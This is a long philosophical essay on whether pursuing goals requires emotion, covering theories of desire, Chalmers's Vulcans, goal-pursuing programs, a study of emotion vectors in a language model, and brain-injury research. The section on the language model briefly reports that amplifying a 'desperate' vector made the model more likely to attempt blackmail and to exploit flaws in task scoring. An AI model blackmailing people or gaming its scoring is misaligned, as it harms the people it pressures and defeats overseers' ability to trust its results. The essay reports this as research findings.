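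In *Humean Nature* (2017), Neil Sinhababu relies more on the effects of desire other than motivation. Someone who wants a thing usually enjoys the thought of getting it, dislikes the thought of missing it, and notices whatever is connected with it. People who say that duty alone moved them often show the same signs. A man who visits his aunt in hospital out of duty may feel uneasy at the thought of not going, and relieved once he has been. A desire explains both the visit and the feelings, whereas the mere judgement that he ought to go explains only the visit. This is good evidence about people with ordinary feelings, but much weaker evidence about a being with none, because most of the signs would be missing.

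John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, among others, think that judging something good or required can move a person without any prior desire. A parent who judges that it would be good to go to a school meeting may simply go, and it seems artificial to add that she wanted to. Humeans can reply that on a bad day she might make the same judgement and stay at home, so something else must have moved her on the good day. This reply isn't decisive, because desires also fail to move people who are tired or low, like the mother who was slower to help her daughter but wanted her to be well as much as ever. Tiredness can presumably stop a judgement from moving someone in the same way.

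Smith could also say that if the parent's judgement disposes her to go, it must have produced a desire. The dispute is then partly about which states to call desires, and neither side's answer supports the standby claim. If judgements can move people without desire, the argument for that claim fails. If everything that moves a person involves a desire, defenders of the claim still have to show that every such desire, including the accountant's, needs an emotion.

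### Vulcans, Phenumb and six theories of desire

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who are conscious but have no pleasant or unpleasant experiences. The Vulcans of *Star Trek*, by contrast, have emotions and have learned to control them. A philosophical Vulcan wouldn't eat a good meal for enjoyment or show joy or anger, but she might still try to advance science or help the people around her because she judges these things important. Chalmers knows of no human being like this, though some clinical conditions partly resemble it.

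In 1999 Peter Carruthers described a milder case, a man called Phenumb. He can feel pain, but he has no feelings connected with his desires. He tries to get things and knows whether he has succeeded, but he isn't pleased when he succeeds or disappointed when he fails.

Both characters appear to want things, because they try to get them. Someone who thinks desire needs emotion will say this appearance is misleading. Whether that is right depends on what a desire is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes six kinds of theory of desire.

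The action-based theory, which Smith holds, is the usual account of desire as a disposition to act. On this theory, Vulcans and Phenumb have many desires. The main difficulty is that some dispositions to act don't seem to be desires. In an example of Dennis Stampe's, a nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and this belief makes him more likely to serve that way, though he very much wants to avoid a double fault. Some action-based theorists reply that a desire has the function of producing the action, and the player's belief doesn't have that function. The theory may also exclude some genuine desires. For example, a woman may want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does, and this doesn't seem to dispose her to do anything. Defenders can reply that this is a wish rather than a desire.

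On the pleasure-based theory, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true and displeasure when it seems false. The theory therefore implies that Vulcans and Phenumb have no desires. Galen Strawson supports it with the Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that are fixed to the ground and can't act but follow the weather with interest. It seems natural to say that they want sunshine if the thought of it pleases them. This suggests that a being can have desires without being able to act, but it doesn't show that a being who acts and feels nothing has no desires, which the standby claim requires. The usual objection to the theory is that people are pleased because they got what they wanted, and a cause can't be the same thing as its effect.

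Carolyn Morillo's version would come closest to making the whole argument work, but the evidence is against it. She argued that an episode of pleasure is the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system, and that this same event, together with a belief, starts an action. If she was right, a being without pleasure would also have nothing to start its actions. But rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure independently of the system. These findings suggest that dopamine release is at most one cause of pleasure.

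A third approach ties desire to goodness. Socrates may have held that to want something is to think it good. On this view, a Vulcan who believes that scientific progress would be good would want it. Stampe and Graham Oddie think instead that a person wants something when it appears good to her, much as a face may look to her like Mikhail Gorbachev's. It is harder to say whether a Vulcan would have desires on their view. She would have beliefs about what is good, but people often believe that something is good, such as going for a run in the rain, when it doesn't seem good to them. Animals are a difficulty for both versions. Rats want to get away from cats, but they don't appear to represent anything as good, and if rats can want things without doing so, it is unclear why people would need to. David Lewis also found a formal problem with treating desires as beliefs about goodness.

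Scanlon describes a kind of desire that consists in attention. A person has this kind of desire when the thought of something keeps occurring to her in a favorable light and her attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to count in favor of it. A Vulcan could keep thinking about the reasons for finishing an experiment, so she could have such a desire unless the favorable light has to be pleasant. The theory seems too narrow as a general account of desire, because wanting something also directs attention in other ways. Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game, will notice people talking about the game even if they say nothing in favor of an Ohio State win.

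Timothy Schroeder, like Morillo, starts from the dopamine system, but he thinks that pleasure is only one of its effects. In his view, to desire something is to have a brain that uses representations of it to drive a form of unconscious learning from reward. A Vulcan whose brain learned this way would have desires. But a creature could then want sunny days without feeling good about them or being at all inclined to bring them about, and many people find this too far from what they mean by "desire". Defenders reply that science can discover what desires are, and that the discovery may be surprising.

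Holistic theorists say that a creature has a desire if it has enough of the usual features of desire, and that no single feature is essential. These features include trying to get the thing, enjoying it, thinking it good and attending to reasons for it. Vulcans lack only the enjoyment, so they very likely have desires on this view. Its weakness is that holists rarely say how many features are enough. Someone could insist that feeling counts for more than the rest, but would need an argument for this.

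Agnieszka Jaworska's account of caring has a similar form but a different result. In her view, to care about someone, a person must be moved to act for the other's welfare and also be disposed to feel good when the other does well, afraid when the other is in danger and relieved when the danger passes. By this standard, a Vulcan who felt no emotion wouldn't care about her family, though she might look after them for thirty years. So even if caring requires emotion by definition, it doesn't follow that motivation does.

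### Would a Vulcan really do anything?

Five of the six theories allow a being without affect to have desires. But they only define what counts as a desire, and leave open whether a being who felt nothing would have the dispositions, judgements or habits of attention that count. Kant doubted that it would. In his lectures on metaphysics, he said that rational beings who lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure would know objects without being moved by them, however much their knowledge grew, and that everything would be the same to them. This is very close to the standby claim.

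Chalmers disagrees for two reasons. The first is that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. This is true, but it doesn't show as much as he needs. Someone may feel nothing while renewing her passport, yet do it because she is looking forward to a holiday. If nothing could ever please or distress her, she might have no use for a passport. A Vulcan's plans would have to lead to something else. Chalmers's second reason is that they end in judgements of importance, such as the judgement that science is worth advancing. He separates affective desires, which rest on feeling, from non-affective ones, which rest on these judgements, and says Vulcans have only the non-affective kind.

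Chalmers's other reason comes from neuroscience. Kent Berridge found that rats with raised dopamine levels ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips no more often when they ate it. They could even be motivated to eat food that seemed to disgust them. Rats with very little dopamine took so little interest in food that they might starve unless fed, but they still showed the usual signs of pleasure at a sweet taste. Motivation and pleasure can therefore occur without each other on particular occasions. Given this, Chalmers finds it hard to see why a being without the capacity for affect couldn't be motivated. That is plausible, but the rat experiments don't prove it, because the rats still had that capacity and it may have shaped what they learned to pursue.

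The same doubt applies to a Vulcan's judgements. The LessWrong commenter who condemned the tyrant thought that such judgements begin in feeling. If so, a being who had never felt anything might never judge anything important. But a person who lost her feelings at forty might keep the judgements she had already formed. She could also adopt other people's judgements, as children do with much of what they believe. So a mind that never had emotions may differ greatly from one that lost them, and people who worry about purging their emotions would be in the second group.

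### Desire as pleasure in what one imagines

In a recent paper, *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Declan Smithies defends the link between desire and feeling. He begins by repairing Strawson's theory. In his example, Charlotte once saw a sport called bossaball on television and wants to watch it again, partly because she doesn't know whether she ever will. She would lose interest if she came to believe either that she would see it or that she never would. So she has a desire but no disposition to be pleased when she thinks it is satisfied, or displeased when she thinks it is not. Smithies concludes that to want something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines having it, or displeasure in what one imagines when one imagines not having it.

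This theory fits unhappy desires well. Helena, in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, is miserable because Demetrius doesn't love her, but the thought of him loving her gives her pleasure. The theory also explains how people know what they want. A woman can find out whether she wants another glass of wine by thinking of having one and noticing how the thought feels, without having to watch her own behavior.

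Smithies's main argument concerns reasons and uses an example from Warren Quinn, who imagined a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees turned off. The man doesn't want to hear music, news, or anything else. Smithies thinks he has no reason to turn the radios on, because the act is pointless from his own point of view. Since wanting something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it, the man doesn't want the radios on, even though he is motivated to turn them on. The missing element is pleasure in the thought of a radio being on.

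Chalmers is inclined to say that the man does want to turn radios on and has some reason to, though not a very good one. His stronger reply is that Vulcans are different. A Vulcan at her microscope believes that her work will advance science and that science is important, so the work is not pointless from her point of view. Smithies objects that such beliefs can't be the source of her reasons. If nothing justifies the belief that science is important, it can't justify what she does, and if something does justify it, the belief only passes that justification on. Chalmers answers that a similar argument could be made against any justified belief, including mathematical ones. He thinks the familiar replies, such as that some beliefs or intuitions can justify others without needing justification themselves, work as well for beliefs about value. His answer seems right. The radio man is missing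 something, but a belief that radios ought to be on might supply it as well as pleasure would.

Even if Smithies is right about desire, he gives the standby claim less support than one might expect, because he rejects the Humean theory of motivation. He considers a man who does his duty without taking pleasure in it or in the thought of it, and who is not displeased by the thought of failing to do it. Smithies says that this man doesn't want to do his duty but does it because he believes it is right. Vulcans would have no desires in Smithies's sense, but they could presumably still go to the laboratory because they believed it was right.

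Smithies also allows that people can keep desires they can't feel. Barbara, who is depressed without knowing it, is watching the same sport in a bar and asks the bartender not to change the channel. She feels nothing when he agrees. Smithies says her depression masks her disposition to feel pleasure without removing it. So if someone's feelings stopped, we couldn't tell from this alone whether she had also lost her desires.

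The answer bears on moral status, or which beings matter morally for their own sake. Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no capacity for positive or negative feeling. In his view, Vulcans, who lack this capacity, have no moral status, and killing one would be wrong only in the way that destroying a rainforest or a work of art is wrong. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that Vulcans matter about as much as humans do. Luke Roelofs takes a middle position, basing moral status on motivating consciousness, meaning any conscious state that gives its owner reasons to act. This may include a conscious belief that something is worth doing. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, agrees with Smithies that fulfilling a desire benefits a being only if affect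 is involved, but argues that affect can occur without consciousness. If so, some beings with no experiences could have lives that go well or badly for them.

### Machines that pursue goals

Unlike the fictional Vulcans, a chess program looks like a real counterexample to the claim that nothing can pursue a goal without emotion. When its opponent blocks its plan, it changes the plan and keeps working towards checkmate, and few people believe it feels anything.

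The usual reply is that the program has no desires. Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from wanting it in a merely behavioral sense, which is being disposed to try to get it. The program has at most the behavioral kind of want. Smithies could compare it with the man who turns on radios. Helm's distinction between having goals that matter to one and merely being goal-directed supports the same reply.

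The reply may be correct, but it weakens the standby argument. If the program does have desires, then desire doesn't need emotion. If it has none, then something can pursue a goal and overcome obstacles without desire, which casts doubt on the premise that motivation needs desire. A defender can still say that the program isn't motivated either, because only a being to whom things matter has motives. But a person who lost all her emotions might have no motivation in this demanding sense and still go to work, feed her children and answer her letters. It would be wrong to compare her to a computer in standby mode, since a running computer also does a great deal without emotions.

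Programs trained by reinforcement learning are a less clear counterexample. Such a program receives a numerical reward for doing well and adjusts itself to get more. Schroeder's theory might attribute desires to it. Some people also propose that affect is nothing more than reward, or expected reward, in such a system, though Chalmers notes that there is little consensus about this. If this proposal is right, the program has affect and can't serve as a counterexample. A chess program with hand-written rules avoids this complication.

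These machines show that pursuing a goal doesn't generally require emotion, but not that humans can do it without emotion. The human brain may have evolved to rely on affect for functions that an engineer could implement in another way.

### Emotion concepts in a language model

Large language models learn a great deal about emotion by learning to predict human writing. Predicting what a frustrated customer will write next is easier for a model that represents his frustration. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined whether such representations affect the preferences of one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*).

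The researchers chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each word in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity on the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. This left a pattern of activity characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For instance, when a user reported having taken a painkiller and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was dangerously high.

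To measure preferences, the researchers described 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two activities in every pair, presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

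To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices or only correlate with them, the researchers divided the activities into two equal groups. While the model read the descriptions in one group, they added an emotion vector to its internal activity, then asked for its preferences again. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. These changes are large. On the same scale in chess, a player with a 212-point lead wins about 77 percent of the time. Across all 35 vectors tested, the more strongly a vector had correlated with high ratings in the first experiment, the more adding it raised ratings in the second (a correlation of 0.85).

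Altering representations of emotion changed the model's stated preferences. It also changed the model's behavior. In other tests, strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to attempt blackmail and to exploit flaws in how a task was scored. These results may give some support to the view that preference depends on emotion, since even a machine seems to use something like emotion in choosing.

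One reason for caution is that the researchers added the vectors while the model was reading the descriptions, so it may have come to represent the activities as more pleasant or more hostile. A person told that a party will be full of hostile strangers may decide not to go, even though she likes the same kind of party as before. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything, and they don't try to settle whether it could. The vectors respond similarly to the emotions of the model, its user or a character in a story, and they track the emotion relevant to the current words rather than a mood that lasts through the conversation. If the model feels nothing, it has preferences without affect, which is evidence against the standby claim, at least on theories in which preference doesn't require feeling. If it does feel something, it isn't a counterexample.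 The preference experiments also strengthened one emotion at a time and never removed them all, so they don't show whether the model would have any preferences without them.

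## What do brain injury and illness show?

Injuries and illnesses sometimes take away part of a person's emotional life, so they can show what happens to her goals where an experiment would be unethical. When one commenter on the LessWrong thread said that the standby claim could use testing, another answered that abulia, a disorder in which people lose much of their initiative, had in effect tested it already. The thread also contains a story about people with brain damage who can't choose between breakfast cereals. If the story is true, it counts against the standby claim, because these people still went out to buy food.

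### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

The cereal story comes from the work of Antonio Damasio, a neurologist who studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. His best-known patient lost this region on both sides of the brain because of a tumor. Damasio calls him Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994), but scientific papers call him EVR. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) treats Elliot and EVR as the same man, so the popular stories about Elliot should agree with the published results for EVR.

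Elliot's memory, attention and social knowledge were normal or better on laboratory tests, but in daily life he couldn't plan ahead and kept choosing unsuitable friends, business partners and activities. He scored so high on intelligence tests that people thought he was faking illness. In later tests, he and similar patients had difficulty expressing emotion. Their physical responses and reported feelings were also abnormal when they were shown emotional material, but not when they were shown neutral material. Damasio suspected that these emotional problems were why they made bad decisions.

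His explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. Suppose Nora considers lending money to a friend who has never paid her back. According to the hypothesis, the thought sets off a bodily reaction, or her brain simulates one, and this marks the option as bad. Nora may feel her stomach sink or notice nothing, but either way she drops the idea and saves her reasoning for more promising ones. Someone without these markers would have to work out the pros and cons of every option. When that was too complicated, he would either put off the decision or choose something that other people would reject at once.

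Under the hypothesis, emotion helps a person choose between options, which is different from supplying the person's goals. Damasio thought that Elliot's cold-blooded reasoning made his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat". A person's options might look equally good to him because he doesn't care how anything turns out, or because he cares about the results but can't use this to choose. When researchers gave Elliot imaginary social problems, he thought of plenty of sensible solutions and then remarked, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Someone in either condition could have said this. But Elliot also went into business and married again after his operation, so he must still have wanted some things.

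Many readers have drawn a stronger conclusion from Damasio's work than his hypothesis supports. In the LessWrong post *Spock's Dirty Little Secret*, pjeby cites the work to support the claim that "you can't have a purpose, without an emotion". He compares a person without emotions to Kai, an undead assassin in a science-fiction series who has no goals of his own and mostly does what others ask. Unlike Kai, Elliot pursued projects of his own, though he had too many and most of them went badly.

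### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others at the University of Iowa designed a card game to reproduce these difficulties in the laboratory. The player receives $2,000 in play money and picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. The experimenter tells her to win as much as she can and warns her that some decks are worse than others. Each card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a penalty. In one of the $100 decks, one card in ten costs $1,250, so ten cards lose her $250 overall. In one of the $50 decks, one card in ten costs $250, so ten cards gain her $250. The other $100 deck and the other $50 deck have smaller, more frequent penalties that add up to the same totals. To do well, the player has to give up the larger payments.

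In the first study, in 1994, the 44 healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while six patients with damage that included the ventromedial region kept preferring the $100 decks. Elliot played several times and never learned. In a study two years later, the researchers measured players' skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and is a sign of bodily arousal. The seven patients reacted to winning and losing, as healthy players did. But the healthy players also began to react before they picked a card, and reacted more strongly when about to pick from a bad deck. The patients never developed this early reaction.

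In a third study, in 1997, the researchers stopped ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards and asked what they knew about the game. The healthy players seemed to start sweating and choosing good decks before they could explain how the game worked. About 30 percent never could explain it but still played normally. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad but still played badly.

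This last finding seems to support Damasio. The patients knew which decks lost money, and presumably wanted to win, but their knowledge didn't guide their choices. His group called the problem "myopia for the future" and thought immediate rewards attracted the patients. To check that the patients weren't simply greedy for rewards or indifferent to penalties, the researchers also tried a version in which the good decks had larger penalties but even larger rewards. The patients did badly at that too.

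### What the gambling task leaves open

Open-ended questions often miss some of what a person knows, so Maia and McClelland questioned 20 students in more detail in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004). They asked each student to rate the decks, name the one she would choose if she had to stick to it, and estimate what each deck paid and cost. Another 20 students answered the original open-ended questions. Students in the first group who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were best and give figures that justified their choice. They identified the best decks more reliably when questioned than when playing. The first group also played about as well as the second, so the detailed questions probably hadn't taught them the game. If players know which decks are bad, they may sweat because of what they know, and the sweating needn't guide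 their choices at all.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They also said that the hypothesis concerns whether emotional signals help people reason, and that it matters little whether those signals are unconscious. Dunn and colleagues regard this as a retreat that makes the hypothesis hard to tell apart from its rivals. The retreat has little effect on the standby claim, which depends on whether people need emotion, conscious or not, to pursue a goal.

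It is also unclear what the sweating means. In the original game, the bad decks have the largest wins and losses as well as the worst totals. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the largest wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose from them. So the sweating may reflect the size of the possible wins and losses rather than whether the choice is a bad one. Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players sweated more before choosing from bad decks, but the moderate players also learned the game, apparently without this signal.

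People whose bodies send weaker signals to the brain offer a more direct test. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that prevents the usual automatic bodily responses, did better at the game than healthy players, and people with spinal cord damage at the neck did about as well as healthy players. Supporters of the hypothesis can say that other signals still reached the brain, or that the brain simulated the missing ones. Dunn and colleagues point out that these two replies leave almost no result that could refute the hypothesis. They also mention a patient, RMB, who had frontal damage and played badly but responded normally to emotional pictures.

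Maia and McClelland suggest instead that the patients fail because they have trouble giving up a choice that has been paying off. The bad decks look good at first. In one of the $100 decks, a player wins nine times in a row before the first penalty. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. In simpler experiments, patients learned which choice won points but did not switch when the experimenter reversed the rule. Some patients with ventral frontal damage could even report that the rule had changed.

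This explanation fits the evidence better than a loss of goals does. Someone who didn't care about winning would have no reason to choose the better decks in either version of the game. The patients chose them when they didn't have to abandon a habit first, so they seem to have wanted to win and been able to act on that desire. Still, the experimenter gives the player the goal of winning play money, and she has to keep it for only 100 cards, whereas Elliot's troubles concerned his marriages and his career.

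### The breakfast cereal story

Popular versions of Elliot's case focus on his indecision. In Radiolab's *Overcome By Emotion* (2010), the science writer Jonah Lehrer describes him spending half an hour choosing between a blue pen and a black one. A presenter asks listeners to imagine Elliot in the cereal aisle, and he and Lehrer act out Elliot's thoughts about sugar, protein and price. Bechara agrees that it would take Elliot forever to decide. The cereal aisle is a thought experiment in this version, but a listener could easily have remembered it as a real event. The program is also unreliable on details. It dates the discovery of Elliot's tumor to 1982, but the case report that Paul Eslinger and Damasio published in 1985 describes changes in behavior that had already lasted eight years.

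Similar stories appeared earlier. After hearing Damasio lecture, Monbiot wrote in *The extraordinary work of the neurobiologist Antonio Damasio* (1996) that such patients can spend hours deciding which of two doors to go through. Discover's *Thinking Faster* gives a better-documented example from *Descartes' Error*, in which Damasio asked a patient to choose between two dates for his next appointment. The patient spent most of half an hour weighing the reasons for and against each date, including his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once.

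The popular story is wrong about the cereal, but the 1985 report describes very similar indecision. Elliot could take hours to decide where to have dinner. He discussed each restaurant's menu, seating plan and atmosphere, drove to each one to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide. He also thought at length about brands and prices before small purchases.

Elliot drove from restaurant to restaurant because he wanted dinner. One LessWrong reader suggested that a survival instinct might make people look for food even if they had lost the emotions that other goals depend on. This could explain why he looked for a restaurant, but not why he pursued business ventures. His injury seems to have left him with goals but much less able to settle on a sensible way to pursue them. Some of his goals may also have changed. He had presumably cared about keeping his job and his marriage before his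 illness, but a doctor who watched him lose both could not easily tell whether he had stopped caring or could no longer act on what he cared about.

He was also very slow to choose a restaurant, yet he entered into ventures and relationships that other people would have avoided. The somatic marker hypothesis is consistent with both, since a person without markers may either dither or choose badly, but it doesn't predict when each will happen.

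The patient with the appointments also showed that less fear can be useful. Damasio reports that the man drove to the laboratory on icy roads. The driver in front of him panicked on a patch of ice, braked and skidded into a ditch, but the patient then drove calmly across the same patch. He is a real-life counterpart to Twin Matt, who walks away from the escaped tiger because he feels no fear. The patient wanted to arrive safely and knew how to do it, and fear didn't interfere. This is only one anecdote, and the same injury probably also caused the half-hour delay over the appointment.

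### People who wait for a prompt

People with abulia do little on their own initiative, show little interest in what is around them and rarely express emotion spontaneously. Damage to the middle part of the frontal lobes can cause it. In akinetic mutism, which is more extreme, patients are awake and may follow a visitor with their eyes, but they hardly speak or move, although they aren't paralyzed.

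Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who recovered from this state after a stroke. She said that she had been able to follow conversations but hadn't talked because she had nothing to say. Her mind had been empty, she said, and nothing had mattered. Hers is the closest case to standby mode in the clinical literature, and as far as anyone can tell she lost her feelings and her motivation together. But the stroke may have damaged two neighboring systems, so the case doesn't show that motivation depends on feeling.

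Other patients are also inactive, but it is doubtful that a lack of feeling is the cause. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, describe a syndrome that follows damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. When left alone, these patients do and think very little, show little feeling, and typically report that their minds are empty. They can respond normally when someone prompts them. Laplane and Dubois distinguish the syndrome from abulia, which prompting presumably doesn't relieve as completely.

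Schmidt, D'Arc and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tested whether such patients respond to rewards but fail to act on them. They compared 13 patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain with 13 people with unmedicated Parkinson's disease. Everyone squeezed a hand grip. In one task, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they chose how hard to squeeze to win money, and the amount at stake varied between turns. The researchers also recorded skin conductance to measure the patients' emotional reactions to the money.

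The Parkinson's patients squeezed harder when they could win more money, but the patients with basal ganglia damage did not. The patients with basal ganglia damage weren't too weak to squeeze, because they followed the instructions as well as the Parkinson's patients did. Both groups' skin also responded to the money in much the same way. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

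Healthy people do adjust their effort to the money at stake. In *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions*, the grip force of 29 participants varied with the money they expected to win or lose. In *How the brain translates money into force*, people squeezed harder for larger sums even when the sums appeared too briefly for them to report the amount. The step from reward to effort therefore doesn't require deliberation, and the patients in Schmidt's experiment seem to have lost this step in particular.

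Skin conductance is an imperfect guide to feeling because it shows that a person is aroused but not whether she is pleased, and she may be aroused without being aware of any feeling. A comparison between two groups of 13 could also have missed a modest difference. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the gambling studies, in which Elliot and similar patients went on choosing cards although they lacked a normal bodily reaction before each choice. The patients with basal ganglia damage had a bodily reaction to money but made no extra effort to get it. The LessWrong reader's appeal to abulia works only if inactivity results from a loss of emotion. At least in this related syndrome, people can be inactive when some of their emotional response is intact.

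It is hard to say whether these patients want the money. On the usual account of desire as a disposition to act, they seem to want it less than other people do, or perhaps not at all. On Schroeder's learning-based theory, they could want it if their brains still learned from getting it. Many people would say that someone who would happily go for a walk if a friend suggested it has some desire to go. If so, the patients still have desires but don't act on them without prompting.

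Some injuries also spare particular desires. In *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues report on PG, a woman with severe frontal lobe damage from encephalitis. She was sometimes impulsive and sometimes apathetic. The only things she did on her own initiative were eating, for which she had an unusually strong urge, and playing games.

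### Apathy and depression

Doctors use "apathy" to mean a loss of goal-directed activity, which occurs in many illnesses, including Parkinson's disease, stroke and dementia. It often occurs with depression, but a person can be apathetic without being sad. Researchers have proposed that both apathy and depression involve a weaker response to rewards, or a fault in how the brain values them. On either proposal, the problem starts with how the patient processes rewards and needn't involve a general loss of emotion.

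Depressed patients' results on the grip test support this. In *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, the chance to win more money did not make them squeeze harder, but arousing their emotions did, and unpleasant emotions worked as well as pleasant ones. Healthy people squeeze harder in both cases. The patients also felt they had tried harder when more money was at stake, although their measured grip force was no different.

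So depressed people can have strong emotions that still affect what they do, yet fail to respond to something they have a reason to want. Their feeling that they had made more effort suggests that they weren't indifferent to the money, and that some of its effect on them didn't show in how hard they squeezed. Anyone who judged their desire for the money by their grip would probably have underestimated it.

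### Wanting and liking

Chalmers defends his Vulcans by citing rats that enjoyed sugar but would have starved beside a full bowl. The experiments on these rats surprised the researchers who ran them. In the 1980s, most researchers thought the brain released dopamine to produce pleasure. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues believed this too, and thought that wanting something and liking it necessarily went together.

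Researchers needed to measure how much rats like a taste without relying on how hard they work to get it. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so the researchers put small amounts of liquid into the rats' mouths and recorded their faces. Rats without dopamine still licked their lips at sugar, which they should not have done if dopamine produced pleasure.

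Separating wanting from liking also made sense of addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Berridge explain why they first thought dopamine couldn't cause addiction. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should enjoy each dose more and manage with less, but nobody thought addiction was like that. If dopamine instead makes people want the drug, an addict can want it more and more without enjoying it more.

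Experiments on people support the same conclusion. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, people who take drugs that block dopamine, or follow diets that reduce it, report as much pleasure as before from food, cocaine or heroin but less desire for more. The paper treats these cases as exceptions. Normally, people want a thing to the extent that it is rewarding, and wanting and liking diverge mainly when a drug or an illness interferes with the dopamine system. This caution seems fair, and it limits what the experiments show about ordinary life. But the standby claim is about what a mind could do without emotion, so it matters that wanting and liking can diverge, even if only in exceptional cases.

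Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means something narrower than desire. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward, or of a sight or smell associated with it. An addict who sincerely wants to give up a drug may feel this pull strongly whenever he passes the street where he used to buy it. A person may also want to finish her tax return without feeling any pull from it. So when rats without dopamine stop "wanting" food, they have lost one source of motivation. The experiment doesn't show whether a person in the same condition could act on a considered goal. The Parkinson's patients in Schmidt's experiment were short of dopamine and still squeezed harder for more money.

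Dopamine seems to affect how hard an animal will work for a food more than how it ranks that food against others. *Putting desire on a budget* describes experiments by John Salamone and colleagues in which changes in dopamine did not alter which food animals preferred when all the food was available without work. When the preferred food took work to get, animals with more dopamine worked harder for it. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* similarly reports that animals with an excess of one type of dopamine receptor were less willing to work for a reward but showed the usual signs of liking it. A rat that stops working for a food may therefore still prefer it, just as a person who can't get off the sofa to make tea may prefer tea to coffee as much as before.

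### Less feeling without inactivity

Most of the patients described so far lost some motivation but kept at least some feeling. People who hope to lose their rage but keep their goals would want to know about the opposite case, in which feelings fade but motivation remains.

Emotional blunting is the most common example. Some people who take antidepressants, especially those that act on serotonin, find that their feelings become muted. They are less miserable and less easily upset, but they may also enjoy music less or be unable to cry at a funeral. Many continue to work and look after their families. Some are glad of the calm, while others complain that they no longer care about things that used to matter to them, such as doing their jobs well, and neglect them.

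The separation claim predicts the first group, and the standby claim predicts something like the second. It is hard to tell why the groups differ, because depression itself causes numbness and lost interest. A patient and her doctor may be unable to tell whether the drug has blunted her feelings or failed to cure her. Dose may also matter. Blunted feelings are still feelings, so a person whose anger has dropped by half may have lost the part that made her shout at people and kept enough to notice when someone wrongs her.

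People with depersonalisation feel detached from themselves, as if they were watching their own lives from outside. Many also report that they can't feel emotions. A mother may say that she knows she loves her children but feels nothing when she hugs them. She may still collect them from school, help with their homework and keep asking her doctor when she will feel normal again. This suggests that someone can keep intrinsic desires, including the desire that her children do well, without the feelings that usually go with them. The evidence is limited because most people with the condition find it very distressing, so they still have at least one strong and unpleasant feeling. They might not want to recover if they really felt nothing.

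Pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to a brain region called the insula, fits the separation claim less well. A patient with it can feel a pinprick and say that it hurts, but she doesn't mind it. She may smile, and she often doesn't pull her hand away. When pain stops being unpleasant to her, it also stops making her protect herself. Pain seems to motivate people only by distressing them, as Tomkins thought hunger does.

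Philosophers disagree about what these patients have lost. Nikola Grahek thought that they feel pain without its unpleasantness, and that this is why they do nothing about it. Colin Klein has argued that they have stopped caring about their bodies in the way other people do, which could explain why the pain doesn't bother them and why they don't withdraw. It would also explain why some of them fail to react to threats that involve no pain, such as someone moving as if to hit them, and this gives his view some advantage. If he is right, asymbolia doesn't show that removing an unpleasant feeling removes a desire, because the desire to protect the body may have been lost first.

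Either way, the loss is limited and doesn't make people with asymbolia generally inactive. They talk to their doctors and cooperate with tests, sometimes holding out a hand for another pinprick.

### Why no patient tests the full claim

The conditions differ in what they take away and what they leave.

| Condition | Feeling | Wanting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
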